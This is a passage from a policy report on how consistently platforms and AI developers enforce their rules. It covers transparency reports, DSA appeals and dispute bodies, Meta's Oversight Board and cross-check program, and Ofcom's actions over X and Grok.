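The standard format also let Trujillo and colleagues make many of these comparisons by computer for the first time, which helped them find the contradictions. They recommend that software check each report before publication. This would catch errors such as using Greece's country code instead of the code for the Greek language, but it would not detect that a company was using its own definition of "automated".

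### Changing disclosure and changing decisions

None of these audits shows that reporting changed a platform's moderation decisions. They compare one kind of disclosure with another, and Trujillo and colleagues say their design can't identify the effects of the 2025 templates. The audits do show that a law can make companies publish much more without making the disclosures reliable.

There is one hint that a report led a company to act. Since 2021 Meta had published a quarterly list of Facebook's most widely seen posts, and stolen memes and spammy links kept dominating it. Geek News Central's *Meta Releases Community Standards Enforcement* (2022) relays a Wall Street Journal story that executives were growing embarrassed and that Meta quietly set up a staff "war room" to deal with the problem. Publishing figures is supposed to prompt roughly this kind of response. But the list showed what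 Facebook's ranking promoted, not whether Facebook applied its rules evenly, and the account doesn't establish how much the war room achieved. The list was also more likely to embarrass executives than a statistic such as a recall of 52%, because anyone could see that the top posts were junk.

Researchers could have used the DSA's staggered start to test whether the law affected moderation decisions. Its duties applied to the largest platforms in 2023 and to smaller ones in February 2024. They could have collected posts from both groups before and after each date and had independent reviewers judge how often the platforms were wrong. If errors had fallen first at the largest platforms and then at the smaller ones, the law would have been a likely cause. The effect of reporting in particular would still have been hard to isolate, because the law also introduced duties on complaints and risk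 assessment. The study would be hard to do now because it needs posts collected before platforms removed them.

### What AI developers disclose about enforcement

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers publish structured reports at regular intervals, building on the transparency reports of social platforms. The proposed contents come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of 100 yes-or-no items on what developers disclose.

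*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives some of the clearest evidence that outside scrutiny changes what AI developers disclose. The 2023 index scored ten developers, who averaged 37 out of 100. Only three of them disclosed how they enforced their usage policies, according to Klyman. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. The average rose to 58, and companies disclosed new information on about 17 items each. For some companies, this included how they enforced their policies.

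Much of this progress didn't last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers at an average of 40, and only seven of them submitted their own reports. Stricter items and a different set of companies explain part of the fall from 2024, but seven of the nine developers scored in both years did worse. In 2024, OpenAI had pointed to a passage on its reviewers, classifiers, warnings and bans. A year later, the index found only a brief mention that a model could refuse to create an image. OpenAI has since published much more about its process, which suggests that companies can withdraw and restore voluntary disclosures as they like.

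The 2025 edition has five items on usage policies. Two cover who may use the model and for what, and all 13 companies received credit for both. The other three cover how the developer enforces the policy, whether it publishes enforcement statistics and whether its rules vary by region. Anthropic received credit for all three, OpenAI and xAI for one each, and Meta for none, even though Meta had been publishing detailed enforcement figures for Facebook for seven years. Experience of reporting on one product evidently doesn't carry over to another by itself.

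Anthropic's full marks also show the limits of the index. Its totals for bans, appeals and reversals satisfy the item on statistics, but they don't reveal how many bans were wrong. The 2025 edition dropped earlier items on whether developers justify their enforcement actions and allow appeals. A developer can therefore get a perfect score for its usage policy even if outsiders can't tell whether it enforces that policy consistently.

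### The figures that would reveal inconsistency

A useful report could be short. Each figure below would test a different part of consistent enforcement, and a developer could produce them all from its existing records and some extra reviewing.

| Figure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Error rate in a random sample of bans, by rule, language and customer type | Whether some groups suffer more wrongful bans |
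| Error rate in a random sample of flags that staff dismissed, with the same breakdown | Whether staff are more lenient with some groups |
| How often two reviewers, working separately, reach the same decision on the same case | How much the outcome depends on who reads the chat |
| Decisions on a fixed set of old cases, repeated every six months | Whether practice has changed while the rule has not |
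| Outcome and delay, by whether the case came from the press, an ordinary report or the company's own detection | Whether publicity gets a different response |

A separate breakdown by customer type (free users, paying subscribers and businesses on the API) is worthwhile because developers have the strongest financial reason to be lenient with large customers, and because a total of millions of bans will consist almost entirely of bans on individuals.

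A developer could afford the extra reviewing. Checking 1,000 bans for each of ten languages, ten rules and three customer types would take at most 23,000 reviews, and fewer if the same ban were used in several breakdowns. At five minutes each, that is about 1,900 hours, or roughly one person's working year. Samples of this size would usually be enough to distinguish a 3% error rate from a 6% one. They would miss a narrower problem, such as one confined to a single rule in one language, but checking 1,000 bans for each of the 300 combinations of language, rule and customer type would take 300,000 reviews. A developer could instead look more closely wherever the simpler figures seemed odd.

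The reviews should be blind, and the team responsible for the bans shouldn't choose the sample, because staff who want a good score could pick easy cases. An outside firm could check this, but it would have to judge some of the sampled cases again, which EY did not do.

Publishing these figures could show people where enforcement is weakest, which is a stronger objection than the usual worry about secret thresholds. If a developer revealed that it missed 40% of violations in Portuguese and 5% in English, people planning fraud would know to write in Portuguese. The developer could share the detailed figures on missed violations only with auditors and publish those on wrongful bans, which are much less useful to criminals. The law won't force every developer to do even that. The EU requires error measures by language only from very large services, and Anthropic has too few users in the EU to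 qualify.

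## Whether appeals and explanations made moderation more consistent

Large platforms now explain their moderation decisions and let users appeal them, which could improve moderation in three ways. An appeal can correct a single decision. A run of successful appeals can lead the company to fix a faulty rule or classifier for everyone. Users can also learn the rules from explanations and break them less often. Most of the evidence is about corrected decisions and users' later conduct, but consistency depends mainly on whether the company fixes faulty rules and classifiers.

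Without such a fix, appeals can make treatment less equal. Suppose a faulty classifier bans 10,000 people who broke no rule, and 500 of them appeal and win. The company had treated all 10,000 alike, though wrongly. Now 500 have their accounts back and 9,500 people with the same case don't. Its decisions are more accurate but less consistent, and will stay that way unless it looks for the other 9,500.

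### Complaints to the platform

The DSA lets users in the EU contest a platform's decision free of charge, starting with a complaint to the platform itself. In about two years, users appealed 165 million decisions this way and platforms reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). Some platforms already took appeals before the law applied, so these reversals can't all be attributed to it.

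The reversal rate varies widely between services. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of very large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, counts 17.7 million full or partial reversals among 45.3 million decided complaints, or 39.1%. TikTok reversed 46.2%, YouTube 9.6% and the shopping site SHEIN 93.5%. A shop may take down a listing until the seller supplies a missing document, so many of SHEIN's reversals may not be admissions of error. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes.

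YouTube also accounted for 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions that platforms imposed for "manifestly unfounded complaints". The DSA lets platforms temporarily stop processing complaints from people who repeatedly file baseless ones. YouTube may receive far more baseless complaints than its competitors, which would help explain its low reversal rate. But the same numbers would result if its reviewers were too quick to call complaints baseless, and some people with good cases would then lose the chance to make them.

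### Why a high overturn rate is hard to read

A low overturn rate on appeal can reflect careless review rather than accurate first decisions. Suppose two platforms each receive 1,000 appeals, 400 of which concern real mistakes. One reviews them carefully and reverses 380 decisions, an overturn rate of 38%. The other barely reads them and reverses 40, a rate of 4%.

The rate also depends on who bothers to appeal, as *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) showed in a four-month randomized experiment in r/pics. This Reddit community has over 29 million members, and its volunteer moderators decide appeals against bans. Of 880 banned users who appealed, 438 went through the usual process. The other 442 first had to fill in a form about their past conduct and the community's rules. The form took a median of about five minutes, and only 131 of the 442 finished it.

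Moderators granted 48 appeals in the group without the form and 42 in the group with it, a difference that could easily be chance. But they saw far fewer appeals from the group with the form, so they granted 32% of those, compared with 11% in the other group. The form was assigned at random, so the overturn rate almost tripled even though the bans were no worse. The form had mostly deterred people with weak cases. People whose first message resembled past successful appeals were more likely to finish it, and 91% of those whose first message was toxic gave up.

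Anthropic's overturn rate also roughly tripled in early 2026, but its appeal rate barely changed, so a more demanding appeal form is unlikely to explain the increase.

There are two reasons not to copy the form everywhere. Reddit moderators often restore users who show they have reflected on what they did, so they probably granted many of the 90 successful appeals to forgive users rather than to correct mistakes. A form can also discourage innocent people from appealing, especially if they have to write in a second language or don't know what they are accused of. The group given the form had six fewer appeals granted, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect of this kind.

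### Independent dispute bodies

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the company, but very few do. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided themselves. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) suggests a less damning explanation. The Centre handles disputes about six social platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, and judges whether a decision followed the platform's own policies. It needs to see the disputed content to do this. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre may rule in the user's favour by default.

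| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | Decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed the content and upheld the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Decided for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Users therefore won 88% of all decisions but only 59% of those in which the Centre saw the content. The 85.5% probably includes many defaults too. A default means that the platform didn't cooperate, not that its original decision was wrong.

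Campaign groups submitted many of the cases in bulk, so the 59% doesn't mean that platforms get most decisions wrong either. The Centre overturned platforms in 84% of the cases it reviewed from digiQ, a Slovak group that reports hate speech, and in 64% of those from NEVER AGAIN, a Polish group. Platforms may be worse at moderating Slovak than Polish, or digiQ may have picked clearer cases. Finding out which would require a random sample of posts in each language.

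Account suspensions are the platform decisions most similar to an AI developer's bans, and the process for disputing them mostly failed. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes but got enough content to review fewer than 150. It overturned the suspension in 35% of those. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the post that had led to the suspension, or sent the user's profile description instead. An outside body reviewing a chatbot ban would depend even more on the developer, because the evidence would be in private conversations and the developer's safety flags.

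The Centre's rulings took 65 days on average, and they aren't binding, so winning a case may not change anything either. TikTok told the Centre that it had carried out a ruling in favor of a Romanian user suspended over a post that broke no hate-speech rule. But the Centre had sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from digiQ, NEVER AGAIN and a Belgian group, and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out.

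### Whether platforms learn from reversals

A company could use reversals to improve its system, for example by retraining a classifier on the cases it got wrong. The figures above don't show whether this happens. The overturn rate might fall if platforms learned from their mistakes, because there would be less to correct, but it would also fall if reviewers became more dismissive of appeals.

A test by HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, has this problem. The share of its internal complaints that succeeded fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025, according to *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a parliamentary question by Arimont (2026). Platforms removed only 57% of the content that HateAid reported as illegal, even after the group had used every available remedy. This makes the pessimistic reading more likely, although that figure depends on HateAid's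 judgment of what was illegal.

Research on whether reversals reduce later errors seems scarce, though a platform could study this with its own records. It could choose a type of post for which many users had won appeals, such as breast-cancer photographs removed as nudity, and randomly sample decisions from before and after those appeals. Reviewers who didn't know the dates would then judge both samples. If errors fell more for these posts than for types of post that users had rarely appealed, the appeals had probably helped. Meta's rising precision since 2024 doesn't show whether appeals helped, because Meta also switched off some of its least accurate automated systems.

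### What explanations change

The research on explanations comes mostly from Reddit, where moderators often explain removals in public replies. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) studied a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and found that offering explanations lowered the odds of future removals. Explanations from people had no significant advantage over those from bots, so a platform could automate them. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed users and found that those who received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to post again.

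These findings are correlations. Moderators may explain a rule to a confused newcomer but not to a troll, and the newcomer would probably have behaved better anyway. But a study of about 10,000 Reddit users, described by the University of Florida's Warrington College of Business, also links removals to fewer later violations, especially when users got an explanation. Users also seemed to learn from seeing other people's posts removed. Chatbot users can't learn this way because they don't see each other's warnings.

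An experiment gives stronger evidence for telling people the rules earlier. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) tested a Reddit tool that shows users the relevant rules while they write. Automated removals fell by 34.9% and reports from other users by 9.4%, but removals by human moderators did not fall significantly. The tool seems to have prevented mainly the simple mistakes that software catches. A chatbot could similarly tell the thriller writer that it needs to know whether her threatening letters are fiction, but a stalker shown the same message could lie and say yes.

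Long explanations may backfire. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million moderation notices on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Longer, more elaborate messages were associated with more repeat violations, especially when the original post was harmful or illegal, while messages that gave causal reasons were associated with fewer. People also complied more after notices from bots than from human moderators. More than half of the bots' notices were about account problems, such as an account being too new to post, but compliance was also higher after bot notices for serious violations.

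Zhou and colleagues count users as compliant if they neither post much less nor keep having posts removed, so someone who has learned to evade the moderators would count as compliant. Like the other Reddit studies, this one measures how well users follow the rules, not how evenly moderators apply them. A moderator who enforced a rule only against people she disliked could still get excellent results on this measure if she explained each decision well.

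Explanations might still help consistency indirectly. A reviewer who has to name the rule and the offending message must first find both, and two users who receive specific reasons can compare them. This seems plausible, but the Reddit studies don't test it.

### Appeals that repeat the first decision

Meta said in March 2026 that it would give AI a larger part in judging which accounts break its rules and in handling appeals, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). That month it also flagged Camille Hanson's accounts, where she teaches English to nearly a million followers, for deletion. Meta accused her of fraud and deception but never said which post was the problem, Notebookcheck reports. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't request another. In September, a woman in Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and was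 told within minutes of appealing that her case was closed, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026).

An appeal is useful only if it can reverse a wrong decision. If a classifier wrongly bans 1,000 people, an independent reviewer who recognises 80% of such mistakes will restore 800 accounts. Running the same classifier again on the same evidence will restore almost none. A different AI model might work well if it doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the original classifier. A human reviewer who sees only the classifier's verdict and has 30 seconds to decide might do badly.

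Some mistakes also can't be corrected without new evidence. Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. If the hackers posted the material, even a careful second look at it would have confirmed the violation, because the error concerned who controlled the accounts at the time. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, all without success until the New York Times intervened. ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* recounts a similar case, in which a children's gym in California got its accounts back only after a local broadcaster took up the case. These cases fail the publicity test because the users got results only when reporters became involved, after appeals had failed.

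Meta says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says that humans handle these decisions and that its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about, so those cases don't show that the new AI is worse than what it replaced. But even if AI makes fewer mistakes, more people could stay wrongly banned if appeals reverse fewer wrongful bans. For example, if human staff wrongly banned 1,000 people and appeals restored 600, 400 would stay banned. If AI wrongly banned 870 and automated appeals restored only 200, 670 would stay banned.

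More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. This is a good reason to investigate, but the signatures don't measure how many bans were wrongful, since some signatories may have broken the rules, others may never have lost an account, and many wrongly banned people won't have heard of the petition. Meta's admissions of fault are better evidence that such mistakes happen, though not of how often. Meta blamed errors in its systems for restrictions in autumn 2026 on the campaign of Brazil's president, Lula, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida, according to Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. Meta's Oversight Board has also voiced "due process concerns" about the company's account bans, as Bell (2026) reports in *Even Meta's Oversight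 Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*.

### How AI developers handle appeals

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept appeals against bans, but their public help pages promise little about how they will decide them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and reasons | "May" notify the user with details and reasons | No promise on its appeals page |
| Who reviews | "Our team" | Safeguards team |
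| Deadline | None; "as promptly as possible" | None |
| Access to data after a ban | None described on its deactivation page | Users can export data themselves, with limits for some violations |
| Refunds | No rule on its deactivation page | No rule on its appeals page |

Both describe review by a team, which suggests that people are involved. Neither says whether an AI system may recommend the outcome, or whether the person who made the original decision can also review the appeal. Their terms may cover refunds elsewhere.

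The most useful difference for someone waiting on an appeal is that Anthropic lets banned users export their data. A banned novelist could download her chats and continue the book elsewhere, so a slow or mistaken review would do her less harm. Anthropic also lets people request a review when it has paused their organisation but not their own account. OpenAI asks for context and, where relevant, the dates on which the user thinks someone else had access to the account. In a case like Rodney's, this information would at least give the reviewer new evidence. OpenAI also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, which may deter spam but could also deter a user who isn't sure which rule she is supposed to have broken.

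*Account Deactivated*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, describes an appeal that went wrong in July 2026. The user, who had built more than 30 custom GPTs, says OpenAI first told him that it had closed his account by mistake and would restore it. Two days later, he says, the account was still closed, and OpenAI told him it was upholding its decision to issue a "warning" and would consider no further appeals. If he quotes the replies correctly, at least one of them was wrong. OpenAI could check whether its appeals system confuses warnings with closures, but one post isn't enough to tell how common the problem is.

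With Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, it also matters whether the company blocks only the chatbot or closes the whole account. People often use Gemini through a Google account that holds their email and photographs, and Grok through their X account. Losing the chatbot is a nuisance, but losing the account could also cut someone off from the messages they need to prove who they are.

### Which EU rights apply to chatbots

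On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, will have to meet duties on risk assessment, audits, data access and transparency. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

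The designation doesn't by itself give banned users a right to appeal, because the DSA's complaint rights apply to other kinds of service. All hosting services, which store information for their users, must give a statement of reasons. Only online platforms, which also spread that information to the public, must offer an internal complaint process and engage with out-of-court dispute settlement bodies. Qualified staff must supervise the platforms' complaint decisions, which can't be fully automated.

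If OpenAI removes a chatbot from its public GPT Store, its creator therefore has a strong claim to all of these rights. Someone banned for a private chat has a much weaker claim to the complaint process, since the chat was never public. Whether such a user is owed a statement of reasons depends on whether storing private chats counts as hosting, which is less settled. Bans that cover both private chats and chatbots are even harder to judge. The forum user lost his private chats and his custom GPTs in the same ban. If any of the GPTs were public, he could argue that the ban restricted his use of a platform. The thriller writer, who has published nothing on ChatGPT, would probably have to rely on whatever appeal OpenAI chooses to offer her.

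## Whether independent review and regulators made moderation more consistent

The company that rejects an appeal has usually also written the rule and made the first decision. An outsider with access to the company's records could look for repeated mistakes. Social platforms now face several such checks, including Meta's Oversight Board, audits and investigations under the EU's Digital Services Act, and monitoring by a national regulator of promises platforms have made to it.

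| Who checks | What they can see | What they can order |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Cases that users appeal or Meta refers, and whatever Meta tells it | Meta must restore or remove the post in question; the rest is advice |
| DSA auditors | The platform's data and premises | Nothing, but the platform must respond to their recommendations |
| European Commission | Documents and data that it demands | Changes to the service, and fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
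| Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | X's quarterly figures and evidence from campaign groups | Nothing under X's promises alone; after an investigation, fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue |

### One decision for every 8,600 appeals

Meta announced the Oversight Board in 2018, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Its 21 members, who come from around the world, pick a few of the many cases users submit. Meta must follow their rulings on individual posts. They also recommend changes to Meta's rules and systems. Meta can refuse these recommendations, but it must reply publicly within 60 days.

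In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). That is about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. Thirty-one of the 65 were summary decisions, which the Board uses for mistakes that Meta corrects after the Board asks about them. Facebook responded in much the same way when ProPublica's reporters asked about its mistakes in 2017. Meta's ordinary process evidently missed errors that a second review could find, but the Board reviews very few users' appeals.

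Meta's Oversight Board prefers cases that raise difficult or important questions, so its rulings can't be used to estimate Meta's error rate. The appeals it chooses from are also unevenly spread across regions. In 2024, 33% came from the United States and Canada, 7% from Central and South Asia, which includes India, and 3% from Sub-Saharan Africa. If Meta misapplied a rule mainly in Hindi, the Board would probably receive fewer appeals about it than about a similar problem in English.

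### How many recommendations Meta carried out

Recommendations can affect far more people than rulings on single posts. According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. Meta's record looks less impressive in the Board's August 2025 breakdown.

| Status in August 2025 | Recommendations |
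|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out | 60 |
| Published information shows that Meta carried out part of it | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already did, without publishing proof | 47 |
| Meta declined, in some cases after studying feasibility | 46 |
| Meta left it out of its reply or changed its meaning | 26 |

Published evidence showed full implementation of 60 of these 315 recommendations, or 19%, and at least partial implementation of 34%. The share approaches 75% only if it includes work in progress and work that Meta only says it has done. Meta uses an even looser measure in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, which counts 80% of 326 recommendations as ones the company has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing".

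The Board's data team checks whether Meta has carried out the Board's recommendations, independently of Meta's own progress reports. This is a real safeguard, but published information is better evidence of some changes than of others. Anyone can read a rule that Meta has explained more clearly, but a new page on Meta's website doesn't show that reviewers have become more consistent.

### Changes for users who never appealed

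A successful appeal does not by itself help other people with the same case, and a few of the Board's recommendations addressed this problem. Meta keeps banks of images that reviewers have found to break its rules, and software removes every new copy. In 2022 the Board examined a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that a reviewer had put in a bank by mistake, so the software wrongly removed it for everyone who posted it. The Board urged Meta to recheck banked images when many users win appeals over them. Meta set up a team to manage the banks and a system that detects sudden spikes in wrongly matched content. Consistency requires this kind of learning from appeals, although the Board gives no figure for how many mistakes the system has prevented.

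After a 2021 case about Instagram removing breast-cancer posts as nudity, Meta deployed a new classifier. Over 28 days in 2023, it sent about 1,000 extra posts for human review instead of automatic removal. That would have helped the people who posted them if the reviewers judged the posts correctly, but the count doesn't show whether they did.

The Board also measured the effect of a change to Meta's rule on "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta had been removing posts that used the word about people on its list of dangerous individuals, and it led to more removals than any other word. After Meta relaxed the rule, the number of daily posts that contained the word and drew over 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. But the Board compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, and news from the Middle East could also have changed how often people used the word.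 Tracking a similar word whose rule had stayed the same would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The best evidence on equal treatment between groups came from Business for Social Responsibility, an advisory firm. Meta hired it after the Board recommended an independent study of how Facebook had moderated posts about Israel and the Palestinians. The firm found that moderation during the May 2021 conflict appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression, largely because Meta lacked staff with the right language skills and gave moderators poor guidance. Weak language skills had also caused Meta to miss antisemitic posts. Meta introduced a Hebrew classifier and promised more reviewers who knew the relevant dialects. A repeat of the study would show whether the gap in treatment had closed.

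Meta has been less willing to release data that would let outsiders look for such gaps. The Board found that Meta had wrongly removed posts from both sides of the abortion debate, and asked it to publish regular figures on how accurately it enforces its rule on threats. Meta hasn't provided them, so the Board couldn't tell whether the mistakes were isolated or systemic.

### The cross-check opinion

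Cross-check, the program that gave prominent users extra review before Facebook removed their posts, was the Oversight Board's best opportunity to examine unequal treatment. According to Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program*, the Board had been issuing decisions since January 2021 but announced an investigation only after the Wall Street Journal's story about the program that September.

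The Oversight Board learned things about Meta's cross-check program that journalists hadn't. It found that Meta gave it no evidence of tracking whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones, although accuracy was Meta's main justification for the program. In May and June 2022, users couldn't appeal to the Board over about a third of the content in the system, so the Board couldn't review some of the posts most likely to get special treatment.

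In December 2022 the Board made 32 recommendations. Meta promised to carry out 11 in full and 15 in part, agreed to study one and refused five. It refused to publicly mark the accounts of politicians and business partners on its lists, to tell people who reported a listed user's post that special procedures applied, or to publish how many views violating posts received while awaiting review. Meta argued that identifying listed accounts would make them targets for abuse and false reports. That may be true of a dissident, but it is a weaker reason to hide that a head of government is protected. Without these disclosures, outsiders can't easily check whether Meta still favours the people on its lists.

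Meta partly accepted the recommendation to keep enforcement staff apart from lobbyists, which was the one closest to Douek's proposal. It said it would keep consulting its public policy team on difficult cases but that no single team determined the outcome. Its legal and partnerships teams decided who qualified for three of the six categories of protected users. Even some of the promises that Meta labelled as full implementation were vague. For example, it promised only to "evaluate possible solutions" for giving outside researchers access to data about the program.

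Speed improved most clearly. Meta told the Board that it resolved 90% of the cross-check reviews opened in the first half of 2023 in 96% less time than in the previous half-year. The figure leaves out the other 10%, which may include the longest delays. Still, prominent users seem to have lost much of the advantage they gained from slow review. But Meta kept the lists, so these users continued to get several chances for a reviewer to clear their posts.

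### What the Board can't prevent

In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules and reduced automated enforcement, which changed its moderation far more than most Oversight Board recommendations had. The Board criticised the overhaul that April and made 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). By then the changes had been in force for three months. A body that gives advice after the fact can't stop a company from suddenly changing its enforcement thresholds for all users.

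The Board has also dealt mainly with posts for most of its history, while the main penalty for misusing a chatbot is losing an account. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner (2026)) describes the Board's first review of Meta's approach to disabling accounts, and the Board planned a pilot of account reviews for 2026. When Meta wrongly restricted the protest coalition No Kings that autumn, the Board's co-chairs responded with a non-binding statement on protecting elections (Oversight Board (2026)).

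Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, to which it added $30 million in 2024 to fund the Board through 2027. Meta can't take back money it has committed if it dislikes a ruling. But the Board relies on Meta to answer its questions, and admits that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". Verfassungsblog's *Articulating Legitimacy through Policy Recommendations* (2022) objects that the Board's structure repeats design choices the Board criticised in cross-check. Like cross-check, the Board gives careful review to a tiny selection of posts.

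### Risk assessments and audits under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act makes consistency a legal duty. Platforms must apply their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" and handle complaints in a "non-discriminatory" and "non-arbitrary" way. At least once a year, the largest platforms and search engines must also assess the risks their services create, for example to children or to freedom of expression, and take steps to reduce them. Every year they must pay an independent auditor to check whether they have met their duties.

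Unlike the Oversight Board, auditors have a legal right to the company's data, but what they learn about consistency depends on how they test compliance. An auditor can confirm that a platform has a complaints process, trained staff and written instructions without reviewing any complaint again. That would leave untested whether the platform's decisions were right, as EY's audit of Facebook's figures did. An auditor who reviewed a random sample of 1,000 rejected complaints could report how often the platform had been wrong, and in which languages.

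A company can also weaken the process by leaving a product out. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) reports that X published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. She concluded from the legal and technical links between X and Grok that X should have included it, either as part of its service or as a related system. One of the reports also rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" whose controls were "managed".

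That rating may have looked better before the Grok scandal, because X added its image-editing button only in late 2025. However, the DSA requires a new assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on its risks. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. An auditor who asked about staffing could have noticed this without foreseeing how people would use the button. The European Commission hasn't ruled on Vergnolle's interpretation, and its investigation of Grok was still open in early December 2026.

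### What the Commission has decided

The Commission can impose penalties, but its early cases under the DSA have mostly concerned transparency and design. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its misleading blue checkmarks, its poor advertising archive and its restrictions on researchers' access to public data. None of these breaches was about treating similar users differently, although better data access would help researchers find out whether X does this.

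Two months earlier, the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data, and that Facebook and Instagram didn't appear to let users explain themselves or supply evidence when they appealed. A preliminary finding gives the company a chance to reply and doesn't establish a breach.

The finding on appeals is hard to reconcile with the Oversight Board's account. The Board counts Meta's 2023 move to let users add context to their appeals as a success. In February 2024, Meta received more than 7 million appeals against removals for hate speech, and 80% of those users gave context. Both accounts could be right if Meta offers a list of reasons, such as satire or raising awareness, but no room for users to explain in their own words. Users whose reason isn't listed would then be no better off. It matters who verifies a reform, because a feature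 can satisfy one reviewer's recommendation and still fail another's legal test.

### Ofcom's targets for X

In the UK, Ofcom tried to get X to act faster on illegal hate and terrorist content without first proving that the platform had broken the law. After what it called "intensive engagement", Ofcom (2026) accepted commitments from X on 15 May. X promised to review reports made through its dedicated UK tool within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. It also promised to block UK access to accounts run by banned terrorist organisations, consult experts on its reporting system, and send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year.

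X met both review targets in its first quarterly report, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). But Ofcom said in October that it still had concerns about how effectively X takes down illegal content, as Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* also reports.

Both can be true because the targets measure how soon X reviews a report, not whether it makes the right decision. If X dismissed every report within a minute, it would still meet them. The targets also allow long delays for some users. Suppose X gets 1,000 reports, reviews 850 of them within an hour and leaves the other 150 for six days. The average review time is about 22 hours, and 85% of reports are reviewed within 48 hours, so X meets both targets. If the 150 were all in Urdu or Arabic, the figures would not show this serious inequality.

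The commitments may even have widened the gap between countries. Ofcom said they would give UK users some of the strongest protections on X in the world, so someone who reports the same post from Kenya may wait longer. This is good for British users, but official pressure sped up enforcement in just one place. If X could have reviewed reports this quickly before Ofcom intervened, its enforcement was reactive.

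Ofcom has said it will analyse on a large scale how quickly and effectively platforms, including X, deal with illegal hate and terrorist content once they know about it. If Ofcom compares the outcomes of similar reports across languages and types of user, it could measure consistency directly instead of relying on X's account of its own speed.

### The Grok investigations

In January 2026 Ofcom opened a separate investigation of X over Grok's sexualized images. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and seek court orders to disrupt its business, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns*. Britain's data protection regulator and California also opened inquiries, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*

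By October Ofcom had still not decided whether X broke the law, but its investigation had found that some people who hadn't verified their age could see pornography on X, which led X to change its systems to block this consistently. Ofcom narrowed the investigation to how X handles illegal content and users' reports and complaints, and began deciding whether X had met its duties. A regulator can therefore get results before it issues a fine, though people harmed by the images in January were still waiting for a ruling nine months later.

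Regulators could act against Grok partly because X had built it into a social network. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that the UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact, provides search or produces pornography, and that many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside it. In January Ofcom was still assessing whether xAI's own provision of Grok raised issues it could investigate. The law is weaker for private chats with a chatbot than for what users share with one another, as are xAI's own restrictions on Grok.

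### Outside checks on AI developers

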